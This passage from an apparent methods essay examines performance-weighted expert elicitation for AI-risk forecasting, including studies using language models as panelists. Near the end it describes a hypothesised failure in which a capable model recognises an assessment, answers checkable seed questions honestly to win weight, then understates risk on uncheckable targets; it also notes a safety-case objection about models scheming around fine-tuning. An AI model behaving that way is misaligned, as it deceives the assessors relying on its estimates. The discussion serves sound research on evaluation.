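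The four AI outcomes in the tournament show how much this can matter. Suppose an analyst treats each group as one forecaster. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the probabilities would make them about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Starting from equal trust in the two groups, the analyst should then give the experts 98% of the weight. If all four outcomes reflect one surprise about the pace of AI, the ratio is closer to 3 and the experts' share is about 74%. (This uses Bayes' rule instead of Cooke's formula, but the double counting is the same.)

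The correction can't distinguish bad luck from bad judgment as the cause of a shared error. If every true answer comes in above an expert's median, the expert may be biased, or AI may have progressed unusually fast that year. Calleo shows that a single set of results can't fully separate these explanations, and recommends looking at earlier results for the same kinds of questions. In AI, the earlier results point toward bias. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes forecasters underestimating benchmark progress in 2021 and again in the contest for 2023, after they had seen the first surprise. If forecasters keep missing in the same direction, their errors should eventually be treated as bias.

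A fairer score does not necessarily produce better forecasts. In Calleo's simulations, the corrected weights performed about as well as the original ones or slightly worse, because the original score mostly penalized experts who deserved it. Calleo presents the correction mainly as a way to interpret the scores properly. For an AI panel, its main use would be to show when there is too little evidence to justify ignoring any expert.

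### A usable seed set

A seed set for AI should cover several causes of change, with only a few questions about each. If 20 questions on one theme have a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about four independent ones. If they fall into five unrelated groups of four, with the same correlation within each group, they are worth about 12. No five AI topics are completely unrelated, so the real figure would be lower, but spreading the questions out still helps a lot.

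Separate groups of questions could cover benchmark scores, the price of using models, the computing power of new data centers, adoption by businesses, the unpublished results of trials with human users, and recorded cyber attacks. At least a third of the questions should be about quantities that people who expect rapid progress are likely to overestimate, such as how much AI speeds up experienced workers. Otherwise, the test would mostly reward a general expectation of rapid progress.

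The analyst should fix the dates and sources in advance, close the survey before any answers are known, and score each question on its date even if the outcome seems obvious earlier. Half the questions could resolve in three months and the rest in a year, and the same experts could answer a new set every year. Repeating the test would help distinguish a lasting bias from the effect of one surprising year. Calleo suggests recording each question's quantity, region and period, which takes little effort and lets analysts estimate the correlations later. When analysts hold questions back to test the weights, they should hold back whole groups of related questions. Otherwise, the same surprise will affect both sets and make the weights look better than they are.

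The test questions should have the same format as the target questions. Losses and attack counts call for quantiles, while the probability of an event calls for a longer list of yes-or-no questions. Panels on cyber attacks or AI capabilities over the next two years could meet these conditions now. For extinction by 2100, nobody has yet found short-run questions on which worried and unworried forecasters reliably disagree, so even a well-designed test would not help resolve the central dispute.

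## Language models as the experts

Human experts rarely have time for a long test, but a language model can answer hundreds of seed questions in minutes. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) report querying two leading models about 3,700 times for a total of about $530, which is less than GovAI paid its average survey participant. Researchers could apply the classical model to a panel of language models just as they do to people, with a calibration score, an information score and a cut-off. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 use language models as panelists, and each borrows from expert elicitation, but none calculates weights this way.

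### Weights from log scores

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, by Jiawei Zheng and Jiazhen Zhang, comes closest. They tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten. Each model gave a probability for every option. In each subject, they used a random fifth of the questions as seed questions and the rest as targets, and they averaged the results over five such splits.

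If pᵢⱼ is the probability that model i gave to the correct answer to seed question j, the model's score in a subject with N seed questions is its average log probability:

sᵢ = (ln pᵢ₁ + ln pᵢ₂ + … + ln pᵢₙ)/N

Its weight in that subject, on a panel of M models, is:

wᵢ = exp(τsᵢ) / [exp(τs₁) + exp(τs₂) + … + exp(τs_M)]

The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favor high scorers. Zheng and Zhang normally set it to 1, which makes each model's weight proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to correct answers. A model that typically gave them 90% gets 1.5 times the weight of one that typically gave them 60%. The combined answer is a linear pool, as in the classical model.

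Zheng and Zhang call this "Cooke weighting", but it has no p-value, information score or cut-off. The log score belongs to the family of single-question scores that Cooke criticized for hiding bad calibration, and their results include an example. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen 3.5 Plus was the best calibrated of seven models, with stated confidence off by about 5 percentage points on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was off by about 14. Yet with the two models' overall log scores, the formula would give Claude about 1.7 times Qwen's weight, because Claude answered 88% of the questions correctly and Qwen only 72%. That is sensible if the aim is to get the right answer, but Cooke's aim is different.

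The number of seed questions also matters less than in the classical model, where a badly calibrated expert's score falls toward zero as questions are added. The log score is an average, so more questions make the weights more reliable without making them more unequal.

The first panel had three strong models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. The second added four mostly weaker models: Qwen 3.5 Plus, Qwen 3.5 35b, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-OSS-20b. The table gives the percentage of target questions answered correctly.

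| Panel and test | Equal weights | Log-score weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, MMLU | 93.9 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
| Three models, MMLU-Pro | 86.0 | 88.0 | 87.8 |
| Seven models, MMLU | 92.1 | 94.3 | 93.6 |
| Seven models, MMLU-Pro | 83.8 | 87.8 | 88.0 |

Weighting helped little when the models were similar in skill and more when they were unequal. On the harder test, the weighted panel of seven still did no better than Claude alone, so the weights mainly reduced the influence of the weaker models. Combining models reduced confident mistakes whether or not the panel was equally weighted. Claude alone gave a wrong answer with more than 70% confidence on 3.3% of the harder questions, compared with 1.8% for both the weighted and equally weighted panels.

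The gains were largest when Zheng and Zhang added invented experts who gave bad answers on purpose. In one test, they added five invented experts to three real models. The invented experts were reliable in most subjects but confidently wrong about economics. The panel's accuracy on economics was 67% with equal weights, 85% when each expert had one log-score weight for all subjects, and 89% with separate weights for each subject. Weighting the experts by the share of economics seed questions they got right gave 86%, so most of the improvement came from testing the experts rather than from using log scores.

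Separate weights for each subject require many seed questions. In the panel of seven, with five seed questions per subject, separate weights did slightly worse on MMLU-Pro than a single overall weight (85.9% against 86.5%). With fifty per subject, they did slightly better (87.4% against 86.8%). Language models can easily answer fifty seed questions in every subject, which few human panels could do.

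### Weights from consistency

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, also weighted experts unequally, but not by accuracy. They used a panel to estimate how likely various objections to a safety case were to hold up. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy. The panel consisted of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, assigned to 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. The simulated experts gave probabilities, received a summary of the panel's answers, and answered again, for up to five rounds.

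The weight of each expert in the final average depended on σᵢ, the standard deviation of that expert's answers across the rounds:

wᵢ ∝ 1/σᵢ

Suppose one expert answers 88%, 90% and 92% in three rounds, and another answers 40%, 50% and 60%. The standard deviations are 2 and 10 points, so the first expert gets five times as much weight, whatever the true answer is. An expert who corrects a mistake between rounds therefore loses weight relative to one who repeats it, which defeats the purpose of asking in rounds. If an expert never changes an answer, σᵢ is zero and the formula gives no finite weight.

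Barrett and colleagues had the data to calculate performance weights. They tested their panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended, but used the known answers only to assess the panel as a whole, not to find out which roles did best. By their measure, the panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus crowd, and its probabilities were less extreme. The experts also tended to disagree more on questions the panel got wrong, although this result narrowly missed significance at the usual 5% level. That is a reason to distrust an answer when the experts disagree, but it doesn't show that an expert who changes an answer is less accurate than one who doesn't.

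For the safety case, the panel put seven of the eight objections at between 62% and 73%. It put the eighth, that models might scheme to get around fine-tuning, at 19%. When Barrett and colleagues ran the procedure ten times, the results typically varied by 4 to 7 points. Reproducible estimates are useful to an auditor, but a model with a fixed bias would also produce them.

### Simulated specialists with equal weights

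The December 2025 study by Murray and colleagues needed thousands of estimates for its nine models of cyber attacks. Its human panel covered only one of them, a ransomware attack on a small business. The researchers used five simulated cybersecurity experts for all nine, each a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a different professional background. They gave these experts equal weights. They ran only one round of questions because further rounds had not noticeably improved the estimates in early trials. One human specialist then checked the answers for implausible values.

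For the ransomware attack, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average, and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the panel's. Because the risk model multiplies these quantities together, the human panel's estimate of how much AI would increase total damage was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts' uncertainty did not clearly increase as the AI in the question became more capable, whereas the human panel's did.

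Narrow ranges distorted some of the results. In two of the nine scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied that current AI reduces the expected damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the experts' view that AI tools can hinder a skilled attacker. But the simulated experts had also replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

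*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes four checks that the researchers ran on their simulated experts, one of which resembles a set of seed questions. In that check, the model read descriptions of Cybench hacking exercises and predicted how long the fastest human team had taken to solve each one. The results helped the researchers decide whether to use the method but did not affect any expert's weight.

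Lorenz and Fritz ran a much larger test with known answers. They collected the success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one result at a time, and asked five simulated experts to estimate it from the other results and from descriptions of the agents and tasks. They then averaged the experts' answers after a single round. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true results at 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error on each benchmark was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the mean of the other results would have given errors of 12 to 20 points.

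The correlations partly reflect how easy some comparisons were. On the BountyBench benchmark, agents found 0% to 12.5% of software flaws but repaired 25% to 90%, so anyone who knew that repairing was easier would have got a high correlation. Within a single type of task, the average correlation on that benchmark was 0.71.

The experts' ranges were less reliable than their best guesses. The ranges contained the true value between 39% and 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz asked for plausible ranges rather than 90% ranges, and caution against treating them as calibrated. If an analyst treated them as 90% ranges, an expert with 80% coverage on 20 questions could still score about 0.62, like expert C in the invented panel. An expert with 40% coverage would score about one in a million, even if the misses were split evenly above and below the ranges.

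Lorenz and Fritz then ran full two-round panels on questions that human experts had already answered. For the March 2025 malware workshop, GPT-5.1's estimates differed by 5 points on average from those of the human group with the higher estimates, while the two human groups differed by 17. Because the human groups disagreed so much, GPT-5.1's agreement with one of them is weak evidence of accuracy. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the 2018 ice-sheet study, pooling the answers with equal weights and leaving out the seed questions. For 2050 in the warmer scenario, each model's median was about 6.5 cm, roughly half the median of the 14 human experts they used for comparison. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

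### Answers a model has already seen

An analyst can usually be sure that a human expert hasn't seen the answers to the seed questions. But any answer that was public before a language model's training ended may be in its training data, and the model will then look both accurate and suitably confident.

Lorenz and Fritz checked whether the models were relying on memory on Cybench, whose first results predate both models' training cut-offs. When they asked the models to recall the agents' scores without showing them any other results, the average error was 19 points for GPT-5.1 and 13 for Opus 4.1, compared with under 5 in the main test. When they used only results published after each model's cut-off, the errors rose slightly, to 5.3 and 6.7 points. Memory therefore explains little of the models' accuracy on Cybench. The ice-sheet study is harder to judge, because it appeared in 2019 and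 the models may have read it.

Zheng and Zhang didn't test for memorized answers, although MMLU and MMLU-Pro had been public for years. Their design wouldn't reveal memorization either, because they drew seed and target questions at random from the same tests. A model that had memorized the answers would do equally well on both, and its high weight would appear justified. In forecasts of AI risk, nobody knows the answers to the target questions, so a model could get a high weight by remembering the seed answers, but those answers wouldn't help it with the targets.

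To avoid testing a model on answers it already knows, the analyst can use only questions that resolved after its training ended, as Barrett and colleagues did, and block its access to the internet. In one respect this is easier than testing people, because the model won't have learned about last month's events, so the analyst can use those instead of waiting for new ones. However, few questions will have resolved since a newly released model's training ended, so there may be far fewer usable seed questions than questions the model could answer. The outcomes of many of these questions may also share a cause, in which case hundreds of answers could amount to only a few independent tests.

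### Five personas, one model

Giving a model five professional backgrounds doesn't make it equivalent to five different experts. Lorenz and Fritz found that, in the first round of the ransomware questions, different personas on the same model gave answers 2.4 points apart on average, while the same persona on different models gave answers 4.8 points apart. After the personas saw a summary of the panel's views, the gap between them shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. In a separate test on the malware questions, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the average estimates by only 2 to 3 points.

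One question shows how members of such a panel can make the same mistake. It asked about the size of a ransomware payment, and the briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. Four of the five personas on each model multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The fifth persona on the Opus panel read the question correctly and answered $575,000, but cut its answer to $275,000 after seeing that it was an outlier. Lorenz and Fritz found the error by reading the models' reasoning, reworded the question, and ran the panel again, which would have been much harder with nine busy people. Neither equal weights nor consistency weights would have corrected the error, and consistency weights would have penalized the one persona that started with the right answer.

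Performance weights can't do much with a panel of personas that all run on one language model. If five personas give nearly the same answers to the seed questions, they get nearly the same scores, and their answers to the target questions hardly differ anyway. Weights could make a real difference only between different base models, and even those learn from much of the same text. An analyst should therefore count five personas on one model as roughly one expert.

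Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, raise the further problem of circularity, since the models estimating the risk are built in the same way as the systems that pose it. They warn that more capable models may recognize when they are part of an assessment and give biased answers. Seed questions offer little protection against this, because a model that could tell them apart from the target questions could answer the seed questions honestly, earn a high weight, and then understate the risk on the targets, where nobody can check its answers.

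### From benchmark scores to real harm

Predicting a hidden benchmark score from the scores around it is a fair test of that skill, but the risk models require a different one, estimating real-world use and harm. Jackson and colleagues say benchmarks are most useful for showing that a capability exists, rather than how likely people are to use it or how much harm would follow. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) likewise calls evaluations an imperfect measure of real-world impact.

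The ransomware questions show how much this matters. The panel had to estimate how many attackers there would be if AI could solve the hardest benchmark tasks, starting from a baseline of 10 without AI. The median was 30 among the human experts, 27 on the GPT-5.1 panel and 175 on the Opus 4.1 panel. If w is the weight on Opus, a weighted average of the two models' medians is:

Estimate = 27 + 148w

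The result could therefore fall anywhere from 27 to 175, and the benchmark test gives almost no guidance on where. Both models had an average error of about 5.3 points across the three benchmarks, so weights based on those errors would be nearly equal and would give an estimate of about 100. The models differed in their predictions of how criminals would respond, which the test didn't cover.

Saturation is a problem here too. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the best Cybench scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Lorenz and Fritz's panels made their largest errors on a third benchmark, CyberGym, for an agent that outperformed all those they had seen. This kind of error matters most because forecasts of AI risk nearly always involve systems more capable than any yet tested.

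Results from unpublished trials and figures on future attacks would make better seed questions for both language models and people. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking risk estimates against trials in which novice hackers attempt a task with the help of an AI model. But such questions take months to resolve and cost far more to create than benchmark questions, so the test would be expensive even with cheap answers from language models.
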